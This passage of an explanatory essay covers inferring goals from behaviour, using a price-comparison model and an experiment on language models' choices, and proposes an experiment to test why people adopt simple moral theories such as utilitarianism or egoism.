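where C is the cost of comparing prices once, p is the price she pays just after a comparison, and δ is the proportion by which that price rises with each further purchase. If comparing prices costs her £5 worth of time, the product costs £10 and the price rises by 1% each time, she should compare prices once every ten purchases. Doing so costs her about £10.95 per purchase, including the time, while comparing prices every time would cost £15. Her habit of returning to the same shop would look lazy to someone who ignored the time she saved.

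An economist could infer the £5 from her habit, but then the model would fit whatever she did. He can test it by first measuring the value of her time separately, such as from what she pays for home delivery. He can also predict what she will do when conditions change. If a new app cuts the cost of comparing prices to £1.25, she should compare them once every five purchases. If she carries on as before for years, her habit is no longer saving her anything.

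A correct prediction would still not show how she decides, because she might be following a simple rule, such as checking prices whenever it feels easy. An incorrect prediction might be due to a false additional assumption, for example that she knew about the app.

Zhou and Ackerman's 2026 experiment was a test of this kind. The rankings that predicted language models' further choices well did not predict how well the models would work for an outcome. More of the same behaviour is much easier to predict than a different kind, so a new kind of behaviour is a better test of whether a goal lies behind the choices.

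### Why people adopt simple moral theories

In 2011, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why people accept moral theories that are simpler than their own values. Hedonism, utilitarianism and egoism each account for many of a typical person's moral intuitions, but none accounts for all of them. Someone who adopts one of these theories often ignores the intuitions that conflict with it, or explains them away. If she cares about the things those intuitions protect, this looks like a mistake.

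Dai's own answer was that when many related beliefs fit a pattern and a few do not, people treat the exceptions as errors and replace them with whatever the pattern implies. He thought this habit usually works well, and gave the example of judging the sizes of shapes. Most of our judgements agree with the mathematical idea of area, so we are right to correct one that does not. But he suspected that the habit may mislead people in ethics, because it seems to lead some to utilitarianism and others to egoism. One possible reason is that they adopt the first theory that fits well enough, and their intuitions then shift to match it.

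Some of his readers proposed hidden purposes instead. One suggested that people still act for complicated reasons but profess a simple theory because it helps them win arguments and gain allies. He doubted that they fully believed such theories, since following any simple theory consistently would lead to extreme behaviour, and few people behave that way. Another reader thought that a simple theory is useful for instructing people who act for us, because they cannot consult all our intuitions. He added that it can also keep a person consistent when she is angry or drunk.

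Dai replied to the first of these readers that people's intuitions and actions do shift towards the theories they adopt. The reader agreed, but thought the shift was small and that people sometimes choose a theory to justify what they already wanted to do. Observing people who already hold a theory could not settle this, because their theory and behaviour would agree under either explanation.

An experiment could better distinguish the three explanations. Suppose participants judge twelve moral cases anonymously and then write down a general principle. A third write it in private notes, a third for a debate with an opponent in front of an audience, and the rest for a stranger who will decide new cases on their behalf. A month later, they all judge the original cases again, anonymously. The predictions in the table are inferences from the three explanations, and neither Dai nor his readers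 proposed them.

| Explanation | When the written principle should be simplest | Later judgements of cases that did not fit it |
|---|---|---|
| People discard intuitions that do not fit a pattern | About equally simple in all three groups | Move towards the principle |
| A simple theory wins arguments and allies | In the debate, especially if the audience already favours it | Stay much the same |
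| A simple theory helps to instruct others | When writing for the stranger, especially if he cannot ask questions | Stay much the same |

For example, suppose a participant's principle fits nine of her twelve judgements. If she is discarding exceptions, some of the other three judgements should have changed a month later, even if she wrote the principle only for herself. If she wanted to win a debate or instruct a stranger, she should still give those three judgements when she answers anonymously. If she wanted to instruct a stranger, she should also add exceptions to the principle when she learns which cases he will face, because a principle that gets those cases wrong would not help her instruct him.

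Researchers could test Dai's suggestion about first encounters by randomly choosing whether participants read a defence of utilitarianism or of egoism first. If he is right, those who read about utilitarianism first should be more likely to accept it later. The two hidden purposes give no reason to expect this, unless the order also affects what participants think their audience believes.

The results might be hard to interpret. People may imagine a reader even when writing private notes, and someone who defends a principle in a debate may come to believe it, as the ranger might come to believe her own rule. All three explanations could also be partly right. The experiment would still show which conditions make people simplify more, and by how much. An explanation would lose support if it predicted no difference and a large one appeared.

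It would be harder to show that a person who discards her exceptions is making a mistake. Someone judging the size of a shape can measure it to find out whether the pattern or her exception was right, but she has no similar way to check a moral intuition. If her moral judgements move towards her principle, she may have corrected three errors, or she may have stopped noticing three things she used to care about. Her behaviour would be the same in both cases, and an observer who wanted to call it a mistake would first have to decide which of her values to count as her own.
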